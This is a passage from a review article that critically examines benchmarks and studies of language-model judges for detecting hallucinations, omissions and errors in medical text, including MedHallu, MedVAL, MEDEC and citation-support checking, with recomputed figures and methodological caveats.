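| Flag every answer | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| Flag half at random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| *General-purpose* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.73 | 0.877 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.446 | 0.68 | 0.841 | 0.84 |
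| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.483 | 0.65 | 0.852 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.63 | 0.838 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.372 | 0.64 | 0.797 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.514 | 0.444 | 0.56 | 0.812 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.402 | 0.64 | 0.839 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.556 | 0.49 | 0.676 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.499 | 0.384 | 0.61 | 0.734 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.553 | 0.457 | 0.60 | 0.715 | 0.74 |
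| *Medical* | | | | | |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.49 | 0.424 | 0.54 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.570 | 0.525 | 0.52 | 0.648 | 0.53 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 0.619 | 0.524 | 0.64 | 0.773 | 0.74 |
| Med42-8B | 0.416 | 0.264 | 0.61 | 0.797 | 0.81 |

F1 and accuracy often rank the models differently. Without the source, Qwen2.5-3B has a higher F1 (0.606) than several larger models, but its accuracy is 0.49. It flags about 78% of the wrong answers and 80% of the correct ones, so it cannot tell them apart. Gemma-2-9B has a lower F1 (0.515), yet it flags 39% of the wrong answers and only 14% of the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless cite Qwen2.5-3B's F1 as evidence that size does not determine how well a model detects hallucinations.

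Supplying the source helps much more than switching to another small judge, and raises the accuracy of most of the general-purpose judges by 14 to 27 points. OpenBioLLM's F1 falls from 0.484 to 0.424, although Pandit and colleagues write that every model benefits.

Closed-book scores are so low partly because the questions concern the findings of individual papers. One question is whether mitochondria help to reshape the leaves of the lace plant. A judge that has never encountered the paper can reason about what is plausible, but so could the model that wrote the wrong answer. The scores therefore do not cleanly measure medical knowledge. They also do not measure how much accuracy judges lose when they move from general to medical text, because Pandit and colleagues did not build a general test in the same way.

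### General-purpose and medical judges

Pandit and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models outperform medical ones at this task. They exclude GPT-4o from the averages because it is much larger than the other models. Their reported averages for the general-purpose models differ slightly from those calculated from the rows of their table, so this section gives both.

| Average F1 | General-purpose, as published | General-purpose, recomputed | Medical |
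|---|---|---|---|
| No source, all items | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.522 |
| No source, hard items | 0.412 | 0.432 | 0.449 |
| With source, all items | 0.784 | 0.789 | 0.660 |
| With source, hard items | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.620 |

The medical and general-purpose models have similar averages without the source, though the medical models are slightly ahead on hard items. The general-purpose models are clearly ahead when given the source. Both results are less informative than they appear.

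The medical models' lead on hard items has two causes unrelated to medical knowledge. First, OpenBioLLM and BioMistral barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they flag about half of all answers or more. On hard items, where more cautious judges flag few answers, that is enough for a better F1. Flagging answers at random would give an F1 of 0.5, above both averages. Second, an item counted as hard only if it fooled three models that are also among the nine general-purpose judges, so their scores on hard items were bound to be low. Without those three, the general-purpose average on hard items is 0.449, the same as the medical average.

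When models are given the source, most of the general-purpose models' lead over the medical models comes from the low scores of OpenBioLLM and BioMistral, which are close to chance with or without it. The other two medical models, UltraMedical and Med42, average 0.77 accuracy with the source, compared with 0.78 for the nine general-purpose models. General-purpose models of similar size, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average 0.82.

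Pandit and colleagues also built two smaller versions of the test with 1,000 questions each, using slightly different sets of models. When Gemma-2-9B wrote the wrong answers, the lead with the source shrank to 0.699 against 0.666. In both smaller versions, the medical models trailed by about 0.04 and 0.06 on hard items without the source. Individual scores can also be unstable. With the source, the precision of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is 0.864 on the full test, but 0.522 on the smaller version where Qwen2.5-14B again wrote the wrong answers.

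The fairest comparison in the table is between UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because they share a base model. Without the source, the two have the same accuracy, but UltraMedical has the higher F1, 0.619 against 0.522. It catches 59% of the errors and wrongly flags 31% of the correct answers, while the general-purpose model catches 39% and wrongly flags 10%. In this pair, medical training seems to have made the model more likely to flag an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the source, the general-purpose model is more accurate, at 0.79 against 0.74.

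One pair cannot settle the question, and the format of the test may have hurt the medical models. MedHallu's prompt requires a single digit with no other text, and Warner and colleagues found that medically trained models were more likely than others to ignore formatting instructions while still giving the correct answer. Their own comparison favours medical training. They ran 61 models on a suite of medical benchmarks that includes Med-HALT and MedHallu, and scored each model by its win rate, the share of other models it beats on a benchmark, averaged across benchmarks. MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for its base model, Gemma 3 27B. AntAngelMed scored 0.552 against 0.517 for its base, but Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than its base, at 0.598 against 0.603.

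Most of that suite tests how well a model answers medical questions, which is a different skill from judging someone else's answer. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because medical training can improve what a model knows without making it a better judge. For someone choosing a judge, MedHallu's results support supplying the source first, but they give no good reason to prefer either kind of model on principle.

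### The "not sure" option

In a second experiment, Pandit and colleagues let the judges answer "not sure" if they were not fully confident. The table shows F1 without and with this option, and the share of items on which the judge still gave a verdict when it had the option.

| Judge | No source: must answer | No source: may decline | Share answered | With source: must answer | With source: may decline | Share answered |
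|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.795 | 33.9% | 0.877 | 0.849 | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.762 | 27.9% | 0.852 | 0.888 | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.693 | 47.5% | 0.839 | 0.886 | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.614 | 37.6% | 0.838 | 0.847 | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.666 | 98.4% | 0.841 | 0.836 | 100% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 0.619 | 0.585 | 69.7% | 0.773 | 0.729 | 95.1% |
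| BioMistral-7B | 0.570 | 0.565 | 99.2% | 0.648 | 0.672 | 98.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.484 | 0.488 | 99.7% | 0.424 | 0.402 | 99.4% |

The large improvement for GPT-4o and the Qwen models was measured only on the minority of items for which they gave a verdict. Suppose GPT-4o is given 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, without the source. It gives a verdict on 339. If half of those are wrong and the published F1 and precision apply to them, it catches about 135 errors. When it has to answer every time, it catches about 376 of the 500 errors, with more false alarms. A hospital that let the model withhold a verdict would have to send the other 661 answers to a person or let them through unchecked.

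The option to decline still has some value. If a judge declined at random, its F1 on the remaining items would stay about the same, so the rise in F1 for the larger general-purpose models suggests that they tend to decline items they would otherwise get wrong. The medical models show no such pattern. BioMistral and OpenBioLLM almost never declined, although they performed close to chance. UltraMedical declined on 30% of the items, and its F1 fell.

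GPT-4o mini declined on fewer than 2% of the items, too few to explain why its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668 and its recall rose from about 0.50 to 0.66. The new wording of the prompt must have made it more likely to flag answers.

Response rates between 28% and nearly 100% make the F1 scores hard to compare, because each judge was in effect scored on a different set of questions. "Full confidence" has no numerical definition, and the models applied it very differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a test's instructions state a confidence target above which a model should answer. Another remedy would be to compare judges at the same response rate.

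Most judges answered far more often when they had the source. GPT-4o, given the source and allowed to decline, gave verdicts on 95% of the items, with an F1 of 0.849. Its F1 rose to 0.877 when it had the source and had to answer every item. For GPT-4o, at least, supplying the source worked much better than letting it decline.

### Which errors the judges miss

Pandit and colleagues broke down detection accuracy by type of error for one small judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy was 54% for incomplete information, 68% for wrong mechanisms, 68.8% for misread questions and 76.6% for invented methods or data. They infer that fabrication is easier to detect than a partly correct answer with something missing.

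That is plausible, but the top of the ranking rests on few items. Misread questions make up 76% of the benchmark and invented evidence only 0.5%, or about 50 items. The 76.6% figure for invented evidence therefore has a standard error of about 6 percentage points and may not differ from the 68.8% for misread questions. The types are unbalanced because Qwen2.5-14B chose the type of error itself, which Pandit and colleagues found gave better results than assigning one. But with so many misread questions, the benchmark provides little evidence about the errors that worry clinicians most, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication.

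Results by medical subject have the same weakness. On the 1,000 expert-labelled questions, accuracy was 67.7% for chemicals and drugs, 57.1% for diseases and 53.7% for psychiatry. The psychiatry figure is based on about 67 questions.

A correct verdict also does not prove that the judge located the error. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested this on 300 medical answers, each with a planted error at a known position. Three of the four methods that point to a specific passage located the error well above chance. The fourth, which breaks an answer into simple facts and checks each against a store of medical knowledge, did no better than chance, although developers promote such designs as easy to explain. Detection F1 did not predict which methods would locate the error. MedHallu asks only for a 0 or a 1, so its scores cannot show whether a judge located the error or flagged the answer without locating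 it.

### Are the wrong answers wrong?

Language models wrote MedHallu's wrong answers, rated their difficulty and checked them. *Med-HEAL* (2026) lists this reliance among the reasons that medical models remain difficult to evaluate. Pandit and colleagues present the limited human involvement as an advantage because it makes the method easy to scale, but it leaves two weak points in the labels.

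The entailment check shows that the two answers differ, but not that one of them is false. In one published item, the question is whether visual loss from amblyopia (lazy eye) is permanent. The paper concludes that older people who lose sight in the good eye can regain some vision in the weak one. The "hallucinated" answer is that the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood. This was the standard teaching for a long time, and a judge without the source could reasonably accept it. The item is a fair test of grounded detection because the answer contradicts one paper, but it is a doubtful test of closed-book detection.

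The other weak point is the definition of an error. Pandit and colleagues illustrate incomplete information with the question of how penicillin treats strep throat and the answer "Penicillin kills bacteria." In their example of a misread question, the question is about survival from sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. Both answers are true but unhelpful. The prompts define incomplete information differently, as pointing out what is not true without giving the correct information. A judge that looks only for false statements will therefore disagree with some of the labels, a concept shift that more medical knowledge cannot correct. This may be one reason that incomplete answers have the lowest detection rate.

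The correct answers are also a problem, because they are conclusions taken from abstracts and are full of unexplained references to the rest of the paper. One begins "W-d HCCs were clinically demonstrated not to be early cancer", where W-d HCCs are well-differentiated hepatocellular carcinomas, a kind of liver cancer. *When Rubrics Fail* set out to run rubric graders on MedHallu's 1,000 expert-labelled items but kept only 490 pairs, because many answers could not be interpreted without the source. A closed-book judge may well flag such an answer because it is obscure. The wrong answers, by contrast, are complete sentences that a language model wrote to sound convincing.

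MedHallu's correct answers come from researchers and its wrong ones from Qwen2.5-14B, so a detector trained on it could learn to tell the two writing styles apart without using any medical knowledge. Chundru and Biswas's detector may have learned a similar shortcut from ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval. A wording-only baseline would show how accurate a detector could be using this shortcut alone.

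### Scores since 2025

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most of the other judges in the original test are small, so the 2025 results are weak evidence about the judges a hospital would choose in late 2026. Later results are mixed. *CareGuardAI* tests a component that rates the risk of hallucination from 1 to 5. On 200 samples, it reports an AUROC of 0.770 and an F1 of 0.785, compared with an F1 of 0.667 for a constant answer. The component reliably caught invented mechanisms and unsupported clinical claims, but was weaker on subtle errors that fitted their context.

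After a run of 13 models with MedHELM, a suite of medical tests, AIMS marks MedHallu as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. The two results may not conflict. GPT-4o already reached 0.877 with the source, so newer models could plausibly come close to the ceiling in that setting while closed-book detection remains difficult. Saturation also doesn't mean the judges are ready for clinical use, because the items are single answers of a sentence or two about published research, and half of them are wrong. If GPT-4o kept the recall of 0.87 and the false positive rate of 0.12 implied by its scores with the source, but only 5% of the answers were wrong, its precision would fall from 0.88 to about 0.28.

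## Physicians compared with automatic checkers of clinical text

MedHallu's labels are based on how Pandit and colleagues produced each answer, not on a physician's judgment of it. In other studies, physicians read clinical notes, summaries and chatbot replies, and researchers compared their judgments with an automatic checker's output. Agreement was fairly good in the largest of these comparisons but close to chance in others.

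### How physicians graded the MedVAL outputs

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) introduced MedVAL, a method of training language-model judges to check medical text against its source. Twelve physicians, including five in radiology, graded 840 language-model outputs from six tasks. For each output, a physician read the input, listed any clinically important errors and chose one of four grades: no risk, low risk (review optional), moderate risk (review required) or high risk (rewrite required). The first two grades count as safe and the last two as unsafe.

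| Task | Outputs | Task used in training | Agreement between physicians (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a medication | 135 | Yes | 0.904 |
| Shorten a patient's message to one question | 120 | Yes | 0.560 |
| Summarize the findings of a radiology report | 190 | Yes | 0.861 |
| Put a radiologist's summary into plain language | 190 | No | 0.872 |
| Translate a hospital course into Spanish | 120 | No | 0.943 |
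| Turn a doctor-patient conversation into a note | 85 | No | 0.830 |

Krippendorff's α is similar to Cohen's kappa and is read on the same scale, but it works for more than two raters. Only 15 outputs per task had more than one physician grader, so the α values are rough. Five of the tasks test grounded detection, while the medication task is closed-book because its input is only the patient's question.

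Most of the errors were introduced deliberately. For each output, a model was prompted to produce one of four levels of error, from none to dangerous, and the physicians did not know which. The models often produced a different level from the one requested, and *MedVAL-Bench* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2026), the description published with the data, lists the partly simulated errors as a limitation. However, the physicians based their labels on the errors they saw in the text. They graded 44% of the outputs unsafe.

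### Training a checker without physicians' labels

Physicians' grades serve only for testing. The training labels come from a language model, by default GPT-4o, in five steps.

1. GPT-4o receives an input from one of four training tasks, with 500 inputs per task. The fourth task, putting radiology findings into plain language, is not in the test.
2. It writes an output with planted errors of a randomly chosen severity δ, which is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A clean output goes with it, either an existing expert-written text or one that GPT-4o writes.
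3. GPT-4o then acts as the judge and grades both outputs on the same scale, without being told δ. Let a be its grade for the clean output and b its grade for the other.
4. A consistency score compares these grades with the intended ones:

   M = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6.

The pair stays in the training set if M is at least 0.9, which keeps 1,131 of 2,000 examples. The model being trained learns to reproduce the grades a and b.

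The filter removes only large disagreements. Suppose GPT-4o inserts a low-risk error (δ = 1/3) and then fails to detect it, so that a = b = 0. M is still 0.96, and the faulty output enters the training set with the label "no risk". If GPT-4o misses a moderate-risk error, M is 0.85 and the filter removes the pair. A model trained on this data may therefore also miss minor errors.

For small models, most of the benefit seems to come from training on a stronger model's labels. Qwen3-4B's F1, averaged over the four grades, rose from 0.428 to 0.511 with unfiltered labels from GPT-4o and to 0.527 with filtered ones. GPT-4o had no stronger teacher and learned from its own filtered grades.

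### Agreement before and after training

Aali and colleagues trained five models, and the average F1 for classifying outputs as safe or unsafe rose from 0.66 to 0.83. This overstates the improvement in catching unsafe text. They define sensitivity as recall on unsafe outputs, but their sensitivity, specificity and accuracy figures are consistent only if the positive class makes up about 56% of the outputs, the share that physicians graded safe. The F1 therefore seems to measure how well a model recognizes safe outputs, and a model that called every output safe would score 0.71. The last two columns below follow this interpretation.

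| Model | Published F1, before → after | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.153 → 0.809 | 96% → 56% | 91% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.688 → 0.804 | 65% → 79% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.800 → 0.823 | 64% → 75% | 14% → 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.809 → 0.855 | 81% → 83% | 22% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.858 → 0.849 | 86% → 91% | 17% → 21% |

Nearly four-fifths of the average gain comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which at first flagged almost everything. The average for the other four models rises from 0.79 to 0.83. When unsafe outputs are the positive class, the average over all five models rises from about 0.71 to 0.77, a much smaller gain than the headline figure.

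The 8% gain reported for GPT-4o is a relative increase in F1 on the four-grade scale, from 0.545 to 0.587. GPT-4o's gains on individual grades were not statistically significant, and its accuracy in distinguishing safe from unsafe stayed at about 84%.

Aali and colleagues compared GPT-4o with one randomly chosen physician on the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded, treating the majority grade as correct. GPT-4o's F1 was not worse than the physician's by more than the allowed margin of 0.05. This is a good result for GPT-4o because the comparison favours the physician, whose own grade counts towards the majority. But 90 outputs is a small sample, and Aali and colleagues do not treat the result as proof that GPT-4o equals an expert in general.

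### Tasks left out of training

Aali and colleagues report average relative gains in F1 of 65% on the tasks used in training and 84% on the others. Relative gains are large when the starting score is very low, as it was for the Llama models. The averages below come from the published scores for each task on the four-grade scale.

| Model | Training tasks, before → after | New tasks, before → after |
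|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.125 → 0.407 | 0.121 → 0.373 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.302 → 0.436 | 0.165 → 0.433 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.395 → 0.498 | 0.435 → 0.484 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.425 → 0.485 | 0.505 → 0.550 |
| GPT-4o | 0.492 → 0.540 | 0.548 → 0.587 |
| Average | 0.348 → 0.473 | 0.355 → 0.485 |

The average gain is about 13 points in both columns. For the three models that started strongest, it is 7 points on the training tasks and 4 on the new ones, so more than half of the gain carries over. This is encouraging compared with the detectors that lost nearly all their accuracy when tested outside HaluEval.

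The shift is also much smaller. Every task is medical and uses the same four grades, and the same instructions produced the planted errors in training and testing. One of the "new" tasks differs from a training task mainly in which section of the radiology report it simplifies. The results show that a specialized judge can move between kinds of medical document, but the study includes no test on general text, so it doesn't measure how much worse a judge performs when moved from general text to medicine.

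On the radiology summaries, scores from AlignScore, a general-purpose metric of factual consistency, correlated with the physicians' grades at 0.68, compared with 0.83 for the MedVAL-trained Qwen3-4B. Training on medical text in general seems to matter less than training on the checking task. Without MedVAL training, MedGemma 27B scored 0.482 over all the tasks, and its general-purpose counterpart, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.459. The trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.527, although it is about one-seventh their size. GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 0.545, without MedVAL training.

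### MEDEC and errors in clinical notes

MedVAL's judges usually have a source to compare with the output, but in *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) a checker receives only a clinical note and has to decide whether it contains an error. The benchmark has 3,848 texts, each either correct or with one planted error in the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug or infecting organism. Most describe patients from medical exam questions, and annotators inserted a right or wrong answer into each description. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems. Medical students planted errors in half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A careful reader could therefore find some of the hospital errors by comparing passages, whereas finding errors in the exam cases depends more on medical knowledge.

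The test set has 925 texts. Two doctors marked 569 of them. Their scores are consistent with one marking 255 texts and the other 310, so they apparently worked on mostly different notes. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) added models from 2025. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a baseline in the first row.

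| Checker | Exam cases | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every note | 52.1 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| o1-preview | 72.9 | 57.6 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 71.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5, optimized prompt | 81.6 | 72.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2 | 53.4 | 57.8 |
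| Qwen3-32B, optimized prompt | 70.0 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that doctors still outperformed the models. Their results clearly support this only for Doctor 1, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within 1.5 points of Doctor 2, a gap smaller than the sampling error.

Checkers with similar accuracy can behave very differently. The published recall for each type of error implies that o1-preview caught about 95% of the errors but also flagged about 62% of the correct notes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 63% of the errors and flagged 22% of the correct notes. If only 5% of notes contained an error, about one in thirteen of o1-preview's flags would be right, compared with about one in eight of Claude's.

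OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-5 both scored about 15 points lower on the hospital notes than on the exam cases. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on the public exam material but not on the private notes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because both Claude models and Doctor 2 did better on the hospital notes.

Myles and colleagues recovered most of GPT-5's loss by changing only its instructions. A second model rewrote the prompt using the checker's mistakes on training notes and the correct answers, and a validation set was used to choose which versions to keep. All the training and validation notes were exam cases, yet accuracy rose by 15 points on the hospital notes and by 10 on the exam cases. GPT-5 then scored 78.5%, between the two doctors, who had no comparable practice with feedback. Part of the apparent lack of medical ability may therefore be a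 mismatch between the prompt and the test's definition of an error, which is a form of concept shift.

The choice of prompt also makes MedVAL's one result outside its own benchmark harder to interpret. Aali and colleagues report that MedVAL's training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MEDEC from 58.0% to 63.3%, and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%. But untrained GPT-4o had scored 65.8% with Ben Abacha and colleagues' prompt. If the two studies scored the same subtask on the same notes, changing the prompt affected GPT-4o's accuracy at least as much as the training did.

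### Telling a faulty note from its correct twin

Zhang and Beheshti (August 2026) tested whether models can tell a faulty note from a correct version that differs by one sentence, in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They ran 15 open models on MEDEC's exam cases and on three similar sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. The model saw one note at a time, and a pair counted as correct only if it flagged the faulty note and passed the other. Thirteen of the 15 models each averaged less than 25% of pairs correct, the score expected from random guessing with even odds.

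The thirteen may still have some ability to detect errors. A model that flags notes at random gets q(1 − q) of pairs right, where q is the share it flags, so one that flags 90% of notes has an expected score of only 9%. Models also tend to classify two nearly identical notes the same way. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct notes passed, accounts for the first effect and has a chance level of 50%. The table uses it to compare five medical models with general-purpose models of the same family and size. All figures are percentages.

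| General-purpose / medical model | Pairs right, general-purpose | Pairs right, medical | Balanced accuracy, general-purpose | Balanced accuracy, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B / MedGemma 4B | 4.6 | 15.0 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Phi-4-mini / MediPhi 4B | 12.7 | 10.7 | 52.3 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / UltraMedical 8B | 14.6 | 20.0 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B / MedGemma 27B | 10.2 | 23.1 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
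| Llama 3.1 70B / UltraMedical 70B | 20.0 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 60.3 |

Zhang and Beheshti emphasize that MedGemma 27B got more than twice as many pairs right as Gemma 3 27B. Much of that difference arose because Gemma flagged most notes and MedGemma flagged about half. Medical training raised balanced accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points in four of the five comparisons and lowered it by one point in the other. Its effect on how often a model flags text is unpredictable. UltraMedical 8B flagged more answers than its general-purpose counterpart on MedHallu, but far fewer of these notes.

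On MEDEC's exam cases, the models cited the altered sentence as evidence in 69% of the faulty notes on average, against 13% for a sentence picked at random. But many also cited the corresponding sentence in the correct note as an error. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got 42% of the MEDEC pairs right, compared with 24% for the best open model.

### Mental-health chatbots

A bad answer from a mental-health chatbot is harder to define than an error in a clinical note, where an expert can usually say which diagnosis or drug is wrong. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 labelled chatbot replies, of which 87 (2%) contained a hallucination. The annotators included clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers. Three people from different groups had to agree on each label, and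 a senior expert settled disagreements.

Language-model judges asked directly for a verdict were about 52% accurate. Hussain and colleagues argue that these judges miss patterns of language and therapeutic practice that experts recognize. In their alternative, a language model gives each reply 15 ratings on narrower questions, covering contradictions, invented names, factual accuracy, hedging and professional tone. A conventional classifier then combines these ratings with the judge's scores. It reached an F1 of 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions, meaning replies that leave out something essential, such as a crisis line for a person who mentions self-harm.

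Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.04 at the natural error rate of 2%, but 0.67 on a balanced test. Hussain and colleagues say they obtained their result at the natural error rate, yet they also describe balanced sampling in their cross-validation. The judges' 52% accuracy fits a balanced test better, because a judge that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate at the natural rate. If the test was balanced, the new method's F1 is only slightly above what flagging every reply would score.

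In this comparison, the new method also has an advantage unrelated to expert knowledge. Its classifier learned from labelled replies in the same collection, whereas the direct judge used labels only to set a threshold. Training another classifier on the same labels, but without the expert-designed ratings, would separate the effect of the ratings from that of the training.

People found the task difficult too. After Hussain and colleagues excluded annotators with an F1 below 0.2, the remaining 55 had an average F1 of 0.536 against the agreed labels. The nine licensed mental-health providers averaged 0.426, and the 15 members of the general public averaged 0.667. This is weak evidence that the public judges better, because the groups were small and errors were so rare that some annotators never saw one. It does suggest that the agreed labels are not simply a clinician's view.

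### Why judges and clinicians disagree about missing information

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, studied omissions in answers to patients' medical questions. They counted an answer as incomplete if the missing information could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. One dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians marked the omissions. The other has 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians wrote the marking criteria. GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met, so these labels reflect clinicians' judgment only indirectly.

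Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B judged the answers. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and from 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench, excluding one method that shared its criteria with the HealthBench labels. The medical model was no better than Llama. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90% of the incomplete answers would still have meant reading at least 90% of all the answers.

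The judges again look better when measured by F1. The best F1 on MedExpert was 0.52, but flagging every answer as incomplete would score 0.51, because 34% of them are. On HealthBench, where 77% are incomplete, the best judge scored 0.83 and flagging every answer would score 0.87. Adding worked examples to the prompt often raised F1 sharply, mainly because the judges then flagged more answers. On one HealthBench scale, GPT-5 Mini's F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.67 while its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

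DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, apparently about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician's reason was that the answer lacked a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that it lacked a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as preeclampsia. Comparing only verdicts would count this as a success for the judge, although it had not found the omission that concerned the clinician.

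In 50% to 81% of the false alarms, the automatic judge flagged a gap that clinicians did not consider essential. In 49% to 77% of the misses, it failed to detect the omission at all. The false alarms are a case of concept shift, since the judge applies a stricter standard of completeness than the clinicians do, and clearer criteria might reduce them. The misses are harder to correct because detecting an omission requires knowledge of what a good answer would have contained.

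The lack of a source does not fully explain why these results are so much worse than MedVAL's. MedVAL's medication answers had no source either, yet the trained GPT-4o scored its highest F1, 0.695, on them. Most of those answers contained planted errors, and a judge can check a false statement more easily than an omission, which leaves nothing in the text to examine.

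## Checking medical claims against published papers

A statement that cites a paper gives a checker something definite to compare, unlike an omission. The checker reads the paper, or more often only its abstract, and decides whether it supports the statement. This is grounded detection. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions and found that between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

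Two studies of automatic checkers for this task appear to contradict each other. In one, medical models agreed with doctors less than most general-purpose models did. In the other, two small specialized judges did about as well as GPT-5.

### Doctors and judges in MedCite

In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that adds PubMed citations to medical answers. To find an automatic judge for it, they compared eight models' judgments with those of medical doctors on two questions. The first was whether all the abstracts cited for a statement together support it fully. The second was whether a single abstract gives the statement full, partial or no support.

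Their guidelines give the example claim "Fruits like apples are a rich source of Vitamin C". An abstract about the high vitamin C content of oranges, strawberries and kiwis gives partial support, because it covers fruits but not apples. An abstract about the fibre in apples gives no support, and the two together still do not give full support. Some decisions also require medical knowledge. For example, a judge may have to know that a raised troponin level is a sign of heart injury to accept an abstract as support for a claim about such injury in severe COVID-19.

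The table gives Cohen's kappa with the doctors. The first row is the doctors' agreement with one another.

| Judge | Type | All citations together | One citation at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | General-purpose | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General-purpose | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| UltraMedical | Medical | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 0.41 | 0.41 |
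| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General-purpose | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | General-purpose | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SciFive-MedNLI | Medical | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| JSL-MedPhi2-2.7B | Medical | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Wang and colleagues do not state how many statements or doctors the comparison involved, and they give no confidence intervals. The sample may have been small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini have the same kappa to four decimal places for all citations together, as do GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for single citations. Two such ties among so few models would be surprising if the doctors had labelled thousands of items.

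The ordering is therefore only weak evidence of which models are better. With 100 statements and 50% agreement by chance, a kappa of 0.41 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59, so the lead of two small open models over GPT-4o could be largely luck. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and the two weakest medical models would probably be too wide to attribute to luck, even in a sample of that size. UltraMedical's position is less clear because it scored above all three OpenAI models on one decision and far below them on the other.

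Kappa also falls when a judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than the doctors, even if it ranks the statements well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the open general-purpose models may have seen more medical literature in training. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify, and it would be a surprising explanation for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beating GPT-4o.

### How Jin and colleagues made 1.5 million training pairs

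In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each with three billion parameters, to judge whether a biomedical abstract supports a claim. Doctors could not label enough examples, so language models wrote the claims and supplied the labels.

1. The researchers drew one million articles from PubMed. For each one, GPT-4o mini wrote a claim that the abstract supports and a claim that it refutes. The prompt for refuted claims discouraged words such as "not" and "no", which would have given those claims away.
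2. A search model called MedCPT found the ten PubMed articles closest to each claim, which produced about 20 million pairs. A claim could now meet a paper that disagrees with its original source. In one example, a claim says that aprotinin limits blood loss in liver transplants better than aminocaproic acid does, but MedCPT found a paper in which aminocaproic acid had the lowest blood loss.
3. GPT-4o mini scored each pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement), with 0 for an article that does not settle the matter. Claims went forward only if their articles had received a mixture of scores.
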